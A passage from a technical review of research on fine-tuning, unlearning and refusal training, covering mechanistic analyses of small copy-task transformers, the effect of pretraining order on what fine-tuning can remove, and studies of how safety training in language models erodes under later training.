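Imbalance can also slow learning. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) mixed two kinds of sequence, one in which each symbol depends only on the symbol before it and one in which it depends on the previous three. As the simpler kind became more common, transformers took longer to learn the complex kind and tended to treat complex sequences as if they were simple. Larger batches reduced the problem by including more of the complex sequences in each step. The two copy tasks, by contrast, are about equally difficult, and always copying the last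 letter is almost useless for first-letter problems, so training pushes the model harder to learn the second task. The fading schedule also raises the rare task to half of the data by the end. Starting with the easier task may not work as well when the other task is much harder.

The researchers could use the existing models to further test whether order matters. For every successful model, they recorded the epoch at which it first exceeded 90% accuracy on each task. Some balanced models may by chance have learned the two tasks many epochs apart, although the training mixture was 50:50 throughout. If sequential learning protects the kept task, those models should over-refuse less than balanced models that learned both tasks at about the same time.

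## Inside the copy-task models: shared and separate pathways

Models from the two curricula solved both copy tasks about equally well, but one group over-refused and the other rarely did. To find out what differed inside the networks, Bruijns and colleagues removed, measured and replaced parts of them and recorded the effect on each task.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at every position in the input. Each block reads the stream and adds its output back to it. In both layers, the attention block comes before the feed-forward block. The answer depends on the stream at the final colon after the last block has added its output, so the attention blocks have to move the letters of the unsolved string and some information about which rule applies to that position.

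### Removing the second attention block

Mean ablation replaces a block's output with its average over many inputs. The block then adds the same numbers whatever the input, so any task that needs specific information from it fails. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer averages to zeros, because a value of zero has no special meaning inside a network. The copy experiment used averages over the test sequences. Accuracy without the second attention block was as follows:

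| Models | First-letter problems | Last-letter problems |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |

The researchers concluded that balanced models use this block for both tasks, while imbalanced models need it only for first-letter problems.

A balanced model that had lost the ability to copy would score about 2%, since there are 50 symbols. The much higher scores suggest that the ablated models still had the first and last letters available but did not reliably select the right one for the task. Choosing between the two at random would give about 51% on each task. The actual scores fit models that give one of these letters about 93% of the time, whatever the task. But the scores are averages, and a mixture of models that always copy the first letter and models that always copy the last would produce similar ones. Checking each model's wrong answers would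 distinguish these explanations.

The imbalanced scores have a similar explanation. A model that copied the last letter on every problem would get almost exactly the same scores. Imbalanced models seem to copy the last letter by default, and the second attention block overrides this when the rule is to copy the first. This default would have worked well early in training, when nine in ten problems were last-letter ones. If this is right, the 99.1% does not show that the ablated models could still recognise a last-letter problem.

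### What each block adds to the answer

The model gives every possible symbol a score, called a logit, and answers with the highest-scoring one. Because the final stream is a sum of block outputs, researchers can split the correct letter's logit into contributions from each block. This is direct logit attribution:

contribution of block i = (cᵢ / σ) · w

Here cᵢ is what the block added at the final colon, σ is the standard deviation of all the stream's values at that position, and w holds the output weights for the correct letter, including the network's learned scaling. The contributions approximately sum to the logit if σ is treated as fixed.

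In balanced models, the second attention block contributed strongly to the correct answer on both tasks. In imbalanced models, that block contributed mostly on first-letter problems, and the second feed-forward block contributed mostly on last-letter problems.

The method gives no credit to an early block that supplies information for a later one to use. It also gives full credit to a block that raises the logits of the first and last letters equally, even though this doesn't change which of the two is higher. Heimersheim and Nanda generally favour the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers, which avoids the second problem.

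### Restoring one part at a time

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. The researchers took a sequence the model could solve, called the clean sequence, and made a corrupt version by relabelling its solved strings under the other rule. For example, *kqzbn:k* becomes *kqzbn:n*, and the answer for *jaegm* changes from *j* to *m*. They ran the model on the corrupt sequence, replaced some of its internal values with those from the clean run, and measured how much of the original accuracy returned:

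recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupt accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupt accuracy)

Imbalanced models, for instance, solved 99.6% of clean first-letter problems and gave the original answer on 3.8% of corrupt ones. One patch raised the second figure to 81.6%, recovering 77.8 of the 95.8 percentage points between them, or 81.2%.

The patches targeted the second layer. Attention there uses three lists of numbers called queries, keys and values. The network compares the query at the final colon with the keys at earlier positions to set how much each position contributes, then adds up their values in those proportions. The researchers patched the feed-forward block by replacing the stream it reads. The table shows percent recovery and its standard deviation across models.

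| Restored from the clean run | Balanced: first-letter | Balanced: last-letter | Imbalanced: first-letter | Imbalanced: last-letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Keys | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 99.3 ± 0.6 | 81.2 ± 20.7 | 39.0 ± 34.4 |
| Values | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 19.7 ± 22.8 | 19.3 ± 21.6 |
| Keys and values | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
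| Feed-forward input | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 54.9 ± 37.1 | 89.3 ± 23.8 |

In balanced models, the keys alone restored both tasks. The unsolved string is the same in both runs, so probably only where attention copies from has to change, and the keys determine that. In imbalanced models, the keys mattered most for first-letter problems, and the feed-forward input mattered most for last-letter ones.

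The patches overlap because the feed-forward input taken from the clean run already includes what the second attention block added, so these percentages are not shares of a whole.

Restoring keys and values together returned every model to its clean accuracy, even though the first layer's contribution at the final colon still came from the corrupt run. In both groups, information about the rule therefore seems to reach the final colon through the second attention block. If so, the imbalanced models' separate pathways get this information from the same place and differ only in how they carry and use it.

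The imbalanced models also differed greatly from one another. The feed-forward input averaged 54.9% with a standard deviation of 37.1 points, so it must have restored nearly all first-letter accuracy in some models and very little in others. The keys alone may have restored most last-letter accuracy in some imbalanced models, much as they did in balanced ones. If shared pathways cause over-refusal, those models should over-refuse more than other imbalanced models. The researchers could check this without training new models.

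### Necessary and sufficient components

Two results for imbalanced models appear to conflict. Removing the second attention block did not harm last-letter copying, but restoring that block's keys and values brought last-letter copying back completely.

Bruijns and colleagues explain this by distinguishing necessary components from sufficient ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how ablation tests whether a component is necessary, while patching clean values into a corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. Neither result implies the other. If either of two components can produce an answer alone, restoring one is enough, but removing one changes nothing. If the answer requires both, the model loses it when either is removed, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

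According to the researchers, the first attention block has already written the last letter into the stream, and the second feed-forward block reads it from there. The second attention block can also solve last-letter problems, but it doesn't have to. The pathways are therefore the main routes for each task, but they don't strictly limit what each block can do.

The ablation scores suggest that the model outputs the last letter by default, which offers a simpler explanation. Ablation removes the block's information about the rule, so the model still outputs the last letter. In the corrupt run, the block supplies the wrong rule, which is to copy the first letter, and patching corrects it. Full recovery would then show only that the wrong information was gone, not that the block could produce the last letter by itself.

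### The angle between the tasks

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values. The researchers used one to predict, from the stream at the final colon, whether a sequence was a first-letter or last-letter problem. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe distinguished the tasks well only in the later blocks of imbalanced models.

Balanced models answered more than 99% of problems correctly, so they must have used the rule somewhere. But once attention has selected the right letter, the model doesn't need to record at the final colon which rule it used. A low probe score also rules out only a linear difference, so a more flexible classifier might still find a nonlinear one.

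The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the two tasks' representations after the last feed-forward block, using pairs of sequences that differed only in their labels. In balanced models, the similarity was close to 1 before refusal training and fell gradually as training progressed. In imbalanced models, it started near zero and changed little.

This supports the idea that balanced models over-refuse because they have to separate the tasks during fine-tuning, whereas imbalanced models start with the tasks already separated.

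Bruijns and colleagues propose monitoring the angle between related tasks as an early warning of side effects. In their models, the starting angle is more useful than its change, because the cosine of the angle in the balanced models fell while over-refusal first rose and then disappeared. Measuring the angle takes little compute and doesn't require a removal run. However, they did not report how well it predicts over-refusal in individual models, and a developer would need to know in advance which tasks to compare.

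A low cosine also doesn't rule out interference. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that perpendicular directions controlling refusal can still affect each other when researchers intervene on one of them. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a small network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop reporting one feature. When training could change the compression step, the network could lose information about that feature even if its direction had started perpendicular to its neighbour's. It is therefore worth testing a related task even when the cosine is low, and testing it more closely when the cosine is high.

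### Refusal uses the existing pathways

The researchers next patched the models that had learned to refuse. For a model trained to refuse last-letter problems, they saved internal values from a last-letter sequence, copied some of them into a run on its relabelled first-letter counterpart, and checked whether the model refused.

In balanced models, the keys of the second attention block triggered refusal, and the feed-forward block had no effect. In imbalanced models, the keys, the values and the feed-forward block all contributed. Refusal thus depended on the same components as copying had before fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that refusal training takes over existing pathways instead of changing only the final step from the stream to the answer.

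The patches identify which components carry the information that triggers refusal, which is slightly different from identifying the parameters that fine-tuning changed. A more direct test would be to copy one block's fine-tuned parameters into the original model and check whether that model begins to refuse.

Fine-tuning also reuses existing components in larger models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines how the language model Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. With all other attention heads (the units that make up attention blocks) ablated, a set of 72 heads reproduced the model's full accuracy on this task. The same heads reproduced 97% of the accuracy of a version fine-tuned on conversations, and 88% and 89% for two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of heads had almost no accuracy. The arithmetic versions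 had also added components, giving their own circuits 175 heads. Fine-tuning improved this ability instead of suppressing it, so the study supports reuse in general but not the explanation of over-refusal.

### Thin wrappers over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing ability intact and adds a small transformation on top of it, which they call a wrapper. If f is the original ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

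In the main experiment, small transformers learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string, mostly *a*, and were then fine-tuned to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. The fine-tuned models performed poorly when asked to count *a*. But after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and impaired the ability to count *b*. Linear probes could also still recover the number of *a*s from the models' internal values.

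The same researchers fine-tuned small language models to stop writing stories with plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same as a model that had never seen twists in training. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the other model 31%. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept something that helped it relearn.

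The wrapper study and the copy experiment mostly agree, and both find that fine-tuning builds on computation already in the model. Jain and colleagues often located wrappers in the later half of the network. In a two-layer model, that is the second layer, where Bruijns and colleagues found refusal. The copy experiment also shows that a thin wrapper can do a lot of damage, because a small change to a pathway that two tasks share can affect both, even if the underlying ability survives.

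Bruijns and colleagues did not try to restore last-letter copying after refusal training, so they have not shown that it survived. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, give some reason to expect that it did. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but lost the ability to interpret them in context only after orders of magnitude more steps. Similarly, a model trained on English and French stopped writing French within 100 steps of English-only training. It could at first recover French immediately, but relearned it much less well after longer training.

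Suppressing a behaviour took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while losing the representations took time proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random variation between training batches, which gradually moves the parameters. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps, but losing the representations takes a hundred times as many. This may explain why Jain and colleagues found some weakening of old abilities at a tenth of the original learning rate but little at a hundredth. Refusal training in the copy experiment used a thirtieth of the original rate for only about 940 steps, so it probably suppressed last-letter copying without erasing it.

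Erasing a shared representation could harm the kept task more than suppressing a feature at the output. In some of Samanta and colleagues' networks, two features lay in opposite directions along the same line. Removing that line to erase one feature raised the error on the other from 0.020 to 0.046. Suppressing the same feature only at the output, with the representation held fixed, left the error on the other unchanged.

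### Specialization and over-refusal

To test whether separate pathways go with less over-refusal, Bruijns and colleagues ablated each block in turn and added up the differences between the tasks:

specialization = Σ |first-letter accuracy − last-letter accuracy|

Each term is the absolute difference after ablating one block. Using group averages, the second attention block contributes 97 points for imbalanced models and 9 for balanced ones. Across curricula and training settings, the correlation between the total across blocks and each model's peak over-refusal on the worse of the two tasks was −0.70 in two-layer networks and −0.21 in four-layer ones. Specialization accounts for about 49% of the variance in peak over-refusal with two layers, but only 4% with four.

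Pooling the curricula could produce much of the stronger correlation. Suppose half the models come from each curriculum and the two measures are unrelated within each half. If the averages of the two halves differ by about three standard deviations on both measures, in opposite directions, the pooled correlation is still −0.70. A training setting such as the learning rate could also affect both specialization and over-refusal. And if the pooled data include models that never learned to distinguish the tasks, those models would have low specialization and high over-refusal. The p-value of 10⁻¹⁵¹ for the two-layer networks does not rule out any of these explanations.

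The specialized balanced models are better evidence because they over-refused less than other balanced models trained on the same curriculum. But they appeared only with certain settings, which may have reduced over-refusal on their own. A fairer analysis would calculate the correlation separately for each combination of curriculum and setting, then combine the results. With ten models per combination, unrelated measures would give a correlation stronger than ±0.63 about one time in twenty, so no single combination would be conclusive.

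The weak correlation in four-layer networks may partly reflect the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when researchers ablate the usual one, making it look less important than it is. Deeper networks have more layers where such backups can occur. Accuracy can also miss a large change in a logit if the answer stays the same. But the specialization score measures how unequally ablation affects the tasks, so a default answer can raise it even if the tasks share most of their computation. The weaker result could also mean that separation matters less in deeper networks.

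Testing causation requires changing the separation between the tasks while keeping the curriculum and other settings fixed. Researchers could train balanced models with an added penalty on the cosine similarity between the tasks, and imbalanced models with a reward for it. If separation protects the kept task, over-refusal should fall in the balanced models and rise in the imbalanced ones. Researchers could also freeze the key parameters of the second attention block during refusal training to see whether this reduces over-refusal in balanced models. Wybitul and colleagues used a related approach in larger language models, varying entanglement through training while keeping the data and removal methods fixed. They acknowledge that their training method may have changed other properties. A cosine penalty could have the same problem, so researchers would need to check that penalised models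 still copy as accurately and learn to refuse the removed task as quickly as unpenalised ones.

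## Experiments on the order of earlier training

In the copy experiment, models that learned one task before the other showed less interference, whichever task came first. When the same researchers varied the order of training on sentences that follow or break a set of rules, it mattered a great deal which kind came first. Experiments with larger language models give mixed evidence on whether early or late training has more influence on what fine-tuning can remove.

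### Rules in synthetic sentences

Bruijns and colleagues built a small artificial language of personal profiles. Every sentence begins "This person" and describes five of nine possible features, such as a name, a job and a pet, in any order. Each feature has four possible values and two introductory phrases (for a name, "is named" and "is called"). Each phrase and each value is one token.

A grammatical sentence can still break one of five rules:

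| If the profile has | it must also have | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Name: Alice | Job: builder | 10 |
| Sport: tennis | Location: Sydney | 5 |
| Pet: rat | Music: rock | 7 |
| Music: pop | Location: Chicago | 15 |
| Pet: crane | Job: doctor | 18 |

If two rules require different values for the same feature, the higher-priority rule applies, so an Alice with a pet crane must be a doctor. A profile that leaves out the required feature doesn't break the rule.

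The training set contained 400 sentences that trigger no rule, 400 that trigger at least one and obey it, and 400 that break a rule. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on these for 800 epochs. In the balanced curriculum, rule-breaking sentences made up 40% of the data throughout. In the imbalanced one, they made up 5% at first and then rose steadily to 80%. The other two groups shared the remainder equally. Rule-breaking sentences averaged 40% in both curricula, so the curricula differed only in order, unlike those in the copy experiment, which also differed in how much of each task the models saw. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 200 epochs without rule-breaking sentences, using 20 seeds for each curriculum.

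In the first test, each model wrote 500 sentences freely. In the second, it completed 250 direct prompts, 50 for each rule. Each prompt stops just before the value the rule determines, as in "This person is named Alice and works as a". The score is the probability that the model breaks the rule.

In free text, rule-breaking followed the training data during pretraining and fell almost to zero after fine-tuning, with hardly any difference between the curricula. In response to direct prompts, both groups broke the rules about equally often at the end of pretraining, but after fine-tuning the balanced models did so significantly more often than the imbalanced ones.

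Memorization may explain why free text looked cleaner. During fine-tuning, the models were trained on the same 800 sentences about 300 times each, so they could write acceptable profiles largely from memory. The researchers kept every sentence containing a direct prompt out of the training set, so the models had to apply a rule to a new sentence when answering those prompts. Counting how many of the freely written sentences were copied from the training set would test this explanation.

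Three more schedules helped to separate the effect of order from that of total exposure:

| Share of rule-breaking data in pretraining | Average | Rule-breaking on direct prompts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 5% | Low |
| Rising from 5% to 80% | 40% | About as low |
| 40% throughout | 40% | Higher |
| Falling from 80% to 5% | 40% | As high as with 80% throughout |
| 80% throughout | 80% | High |

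Models on the rising schedule saw eight times as much rule-breaking data as those on a constant 5%, but both broke rules about equally often after fine-tuning. Models on the falling schedule saw half as much rule-breaking data as those on a constant 80%, and nearly all of their recent data was clean, but they broke rules just as often after fine-tuning. Just before fine-tuning, the falling-schedule models broke fewer rules than the rising-schedule models, so a developer choosing between them on that basis would have picked the model that fine-tuning improved less.

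The advantage of the rising schedule over the balanced one also held with up to 40 rules and larger training sets, with one, four or eight layers, and with several learning rates and batch sizes.

Leftover rule-breaking measures incomplete removal, not damage to a kept task. The closest thing to a kept task is the grammar, and fine-tuning didn't train the model against it because all the fine-tuning sentences were grammatical. The experiment is therefore evidence that order affects how well fine-tuning works, but not direct evidence that order reduces interference.

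The result also suggests that learning two things at different times is not enough, because the falling schedule separated the two kinds of data as much as the rising one did but brought no benefit. One possible reason is that the model can identify the task from the solved strings in a copy problem, so it can use different pathways for the two tasks. A profile contains little to indicate that a rule break is coming, so the model may have to learn a single set of habits, in which case the earliest ones could be the hardest to change.

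### Attention in the first layer

To complete a direct prompt correctly, the model has to carry information from the word that triggers the rule, such as "Alice", to the end of the prompt. Bruijns and colleagues measured how strongly the final token attended to that word in each layer. This attention was strongest in the early layers, and imbalanced models showed significantly stronger attention in the first layer.

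They then set this attention to zero in one layer at a time and scaled up the remaining attention to compensate. In the first layer, this made the models break more rules, and the increase was larger in imbalanced models. In a third test, they copied the first layer's attention output from a prompt that triggers a rule into one that doesn't. This made the model more likely to give the value the rule would have required, and the effect was again larger after imbalanced training. Neither intervention made the output ungrammatical.

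These comparisons partly repeat the behavioural result. Suppose a model that cannot attend to "Alice" guesses among the four jobs and so breaks the rule 75% of the time. If an imbalanced model normally breaks it 5% of the time and a balanced one 20%, blocking attention raises the imbalanced model's rate by 70 points and the balanced model's by 55, even if both depend completely on that layer. The finding of greater attention to the trigger word doesn't have this problem, but attention weights alone are weak evidence of what a model uses.

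The timing of learning may explain the effect of order. Under both curricula, the first layer's attention parameters settled near their final values earlier than those of later layers. If most of the data followed the rules during that period, the first layer would have learned to detect the trigger words before much rule-breaking data arrived. Fine-tuning could then use that existing mechanism. Copying the first layer of an imbalanced model into a balanced one before fine-tuning would test this more directly, although the balanced model's later layers might not work well with it.

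### Why gradient ascent drives models apart

A model's training history can also affect removal when the removal method uses only the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call such methods local in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They prove that gradient ascent, the simplest local method, cannot in general bring two models with different training histories to the same retrained model.

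Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and the other trains on them in the opposite order. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters, so the second stage doesn't erase all trace of the first. Both models then take t steps of gradient ascent on the same k forget examples. Once t is large enough,

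average squared difference between their predictions ≥ C · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where C and ρ are positive constants. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let Δ be the difference between the two models' parameters. Each model's update depends on its own predictions and on the labels of the forget set. When one update is subtracted from the other, the labels cancel, leaving Δₜ₊₁ = (I + M)Δₜ. Here M = (2η/k) XᵀX, η is the learning rate and the rows of X are the forget examples.
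2. The part of Δ perpendicular to all the forget examples never changes. The part within their span grows at every step, because M has only positive eigenvalues there. Its squared length grows by a factor of at least (1 + ρ)² per step on average, where ρ is an average of those eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the initial difference lies in each direction.
3. If there are at least k test examples from a continuous distribution, they will almost certainly register any difference within the span. The growing difference in parameters therefore becomes a growing difference in predictions, and eventually outweighs the part that stays constant.
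4. For data drawn from continuous distributions, the two training orders almost certainly produce models that differ within the span to begin with.

If each model's predictions had an average squared distance of at most ε from the retrained model's, the average squared distance between the two models' predictions would be at most 4ε. This distance eventually grows beyond 4ε, so at least one of the models must fail to match the retrained model to within ε.

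With a single forget example of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, a difference of 0.1 between the two predictions on that example grows to 0.26 after ten steps and 11.7 after fifty.

The proof uses training order only in its last step, to establish that the two models start out different. A difference caused by the training seed would grow in the same way. The theorem is therefore mainly about the instability of gradient ascent, and training order is one of several things that can trigger it.

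Refusal fine-tuning is different because it moves the models towards a target. In the same linear setting, gradient descent towards shared labels gives Δₜ₊₁ = (I − M)Δₜ, so with a small learning rate the difference Δₜ shrinks within the span. The theorem therefore can't explain why the two groups of copy models responded so differently to refusal training. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use retain data, which make up much of what developers do in practice.

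### The same four stages in different orders

To test whether training order matters in real language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: instruction following, facts about invented writers from the TOFU benchmark, school mathematics and a safety dataset. The safety dataset came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the same order. They then removed the safety dataset from every model with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with an earlier version.

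Leaving out the safety stage gives the same training sequence in all four cases, so a single retrained model would be the right reference for all of them. The researchers compared the four models with one another instead of training that reference, but this comparison is enough to show that the four cannot all match it.

The table shows results for three of the models after one epoch of gradient ascent. Forgetting is the drop in the average log probability of the responses to be removed, and the other score is the change in accuracy on the mathematics test.

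| Position of the safety dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: forgetting | Llama 3.1 8B: maths | Qwen2.5 1.5B: forgetting | Qwen2.5 1.5B: maths | Qwen2.5 14B: forgetting | Qwen2.5 14B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | −0.05 | 5.3 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Second | 7.2 | −0.09 | 10.1 | −0.01 | 1.4 | −0.08 |
| Third | 8.2 | −0.14 | 8.1 | −0.18 | 2.7 | −0.23 |
| Last | 2.9 | −0.02 | 0.5 | −0.55 | −0.9 | 0.01 |

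The change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20% between training orders in some models. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it ranged from −0.23 to 0.06. For Llama 2 13B, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.36, so accuracy apparently rose after removal regardless of the order.

Every model had the same removal run, but some forgot far more than others, so these comparisons are not at equal forgetting. In the larger Qwen model, the training orders that led to the most forgetting also led to the largest losses in accuracy, so the four results could be points on a single trade-off curve between forgetting and accuracy. When the safety dataset came last, the responses to be removed became more likely, so it is not surprising that accuracy barely changed.

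The smaller Qwen model provides better evidence that order affects the trade-off itself. It forgot the most and lost almost no accuracy when the safety dataset came second, and forgot the least and lost the most accuracy when the dataset came last. Unequal forgetting can't explain the difference in accuracy, because the same order did better on both measures. However, the model lost more of what it had learned about the invented authors when the dataset came second. Llama 3.1 8B also forgot more and lost less accuracy in mathematics when the dataset came first than when it came second or third. Most of these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated the experiment with four seeds only for the smaller Qwen model, and forgetting diverged across seeds as removal went on.

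A more consistent result is that removal was slowest when the safety dataset had come last. The researchers call this the recency effect. They mention one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but there are two in their scores, both with SimNPO.

Part of the reason may be that a model assigns the highest probabilities to what it learned last. When a token's probability is close to 1, its gradient is close to zero, so gradient ascent starts slowly. But two versions of Llama 3.2 1B with nearly the same initial predictions still diverged, as did two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so initial probabilities aren't the whole explanation. The learning rate also fell at the end of each training stage, which may leave a model firmly fitted to its latest data. The recency effect appeared with two learning-rate schedules, but both lowered the rate at the end, so these results don't rule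 out that explanation.

The order of training also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3.2 3B two wordings of the same answer and a third, different response to each of 40 prompts. They tried all six possible orders, and after each one they removed one of the two wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned the removed wording first, the other wording also became much less likely. In the other four, only the removed wording became less likely. A developer removing a fact would want forgetting to spread this way, but it would count as interference if the other wording belonged to a task the model was meant to keep.

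The recency effect seems to conflict with the results from the synthetic sentences, where early rule-breaking was the hardest to remove, but the experiments measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured how fast a response became less likely during a short run of gradient ascent, while Bruijns and colleagues measured what remained after long training on a replacement behaviour. How fast a habit weakens at first need not predict whether any of it remains in the end.

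### Mixing later data into pretraining

If early data has a lasting effect, developers might use it to protect a skill they want to keep. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on about 10 billion tokens of general web text, post-trained them on a particular skill, and then fine-tuned them on something unrelated. For some models, they mixed part of the post-training data into pretraining. Loss of the skill was an unintended side effect of fine-tuning, like damage to a kept task.

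In one experiment, models with 135 million parameters learned about music in post-training and then chemistry in fine-tuning. Pretraining included anywhere from none to all of the music data, which came to between 30 and 300 million tokens. Post-training continued until the loss on music stopped improving. By then all the models were about equally good at music, but after the chemistry fine-tuning, those that had seen more of the music data in pretraining had forgotten less about music.

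The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total. To control for this, the researchers gave every model one pass through the music data and varied how much of it came in pretraining. More early exposure made the models worse at music immediately after post-training, because less of the data was left for that stage, but it still improved what they retained after learning chemistry. The researchers' account of the best split is less clear. They report that retention improved consistently as they moved more data into pretraining, which would favour moving all of it, but they also place the best split between the extremes.

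They then compared models over a wide range of training settings and four combinations of data. The skills to preserve included instruction-following. At the same loss on the new task, models with early exposure retained more of the old skill. Billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern.

The proposed explanation comes from a two-layer linear network. In the simplest version, the strength of a feature is the product of two parameters, a · b. Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, so if both are zero, neither can change. A feature that pretraining never develops will therefore not develop in post-training either.

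The analysis divides features into those that all tasks use in the same way, those that tasks use in conflicting ways, and specialised features that only the post-training task uses. Without early exposure to that task, a model never develops the specialised features, so it can learn the new skill only by changing the conflicting features, which later fine-tuning changes again. With early exposure, the model can also store the skill in specialised features, which later fine-tuning does not change. If a specialised feature has strength β in the post-training task and a fraction α of the pretraining data comes from that task, the feature's strength during pretraining is αβ, which can be large enough for the network to learn it even when α is small.

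The proof assumes that the fine-tuning data doesn't use the specialised features. That may be roughly true of music and chemistry, but is much less likely when a developer removes one of two closely related tasks. Early exposure would then help only if the model learned features for the kept task that the removed task doesn't use. The same mechanism should make unwanted behaviour more durable if its data appears early, which would fit the poor results of the falling schedule in the synthetic-sentence experiment.

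### How the wording of facts affects their removal

Aspects of earlier training other than order also affect removal. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught language models the same facts in different wordings. They trained some models on a single description of each fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", others on several paraphrases, and a third group on short biographies that combined many facts about one person.

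The researchers removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or with task vectors. The task-vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the facts to be removed, takes the resulting change in its parameters, and moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. To score a run, they plotted the model's retention of the kept facts against its retention of the removed ones, each as a share of its starting level. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both decline at the same rate and higher if retention of the removed facts declines faster.

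Models that had learned from paraphrases did as well as or better than the others in 44 of 48 comparisons. This count overstates the effect, because half of the comparisons used a second version of the score that doesn't adjust for the starting level, and the models that learned from paraphrases had learned the facts better to begin with. For instance, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer to new wordings an average probability of 0.68 after learning from paraphrases and 0.47 after learning from single descriptions. All the exceptions were on the adjusted score, where paraphrases did as well or better in about four fifths of cases, often by only a few hundredths.

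Removing only the intended facts was harder when models had learned from biographies. When the facts to be removed were scattered among biographies that also contained facts to be kept, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. Most were close to 0.5, meaning that the models lost both kinds of fact at about the same rate. These models had learned the facts about as well as the models that had seen single descriptions, so poor learning does not explain the result.

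The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to remove everything about 12 people instead of isolated facts about many, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.13. This also made the task easier in another way, because no facts about those 12 people had to be kept. The second remedy, a better test, targeted the same facts as before but rewrote each biography as separate sentences, one for each fact. This raised scores by 0.09 to 0.14. The way the training text presents facts about the same person can therefore affect how easy they are to separate.

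This resembles the result for the balanced copy models, which learned two tasks together and often developed a shared pathway. But Wu and colleagues didn't examine their models' internal representations, so entanglement is only a plausible explanation. They also studied facts learned in fine-tuning, and haven't shown that rewriting pretraining text would have the same effect. A developer would usually have to guess which facts people will later want removed, but could separate facts into sentences without knowing this.

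### Safety text early or late

The strongest evidence that late data matters comes from refusals of harmful requests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took six copies of a one-billion-parameter language model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens, using a different kind of text for each, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

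All six copies then had the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and afterwards they refused about equally often. Finally, the researchers trained them on pairs of better and worse answers to make them more helpful, which also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points in the copies trained earlier on web text and 24.0 points in those trained on safety text, although the safety-text copies had not started out refusing more.

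The same difference appeared when the last stage was reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. Both models learned to solve nearly 60% of the problems, but refusals fell by 16.9 points after web text and by 6.1 after safety text. A second model family, Pythia, showed a similar pattern, though its models started with different refusal rates.

The researchers trained two models on the same safety text and the same 500 million tokens of filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how far each model's refusal rate then fell, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests.

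| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The protection largely disappeared when the safety text came first. Both models saw the same text, so total exposure can't explain the difference. However, the evidence for an effect of order is weaker than three seeds might suggest, because the seeds varied the later training and evaluation. Each order seems to have been tested with a single run of the pretraining stage being compared.

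The experiment also doesn't test early pretraining. Both kinds of text came after the first 49 billion tokens, so "first" means only about 1% of training earlier than "last". The result shows that another 500 million tokens of web text can erase the effect of safety text the model was trained on just before. Safety text spread through the first half of pretraining might have a different effect.

The protection also shrank as the final stage became a smaller part of training. It was 9.1 points when the final 500 million tokens came after 49 billion, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point result had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, so it is compatible with no effect. Developers of large models would probably need a much longer final stage to get the same benefit.

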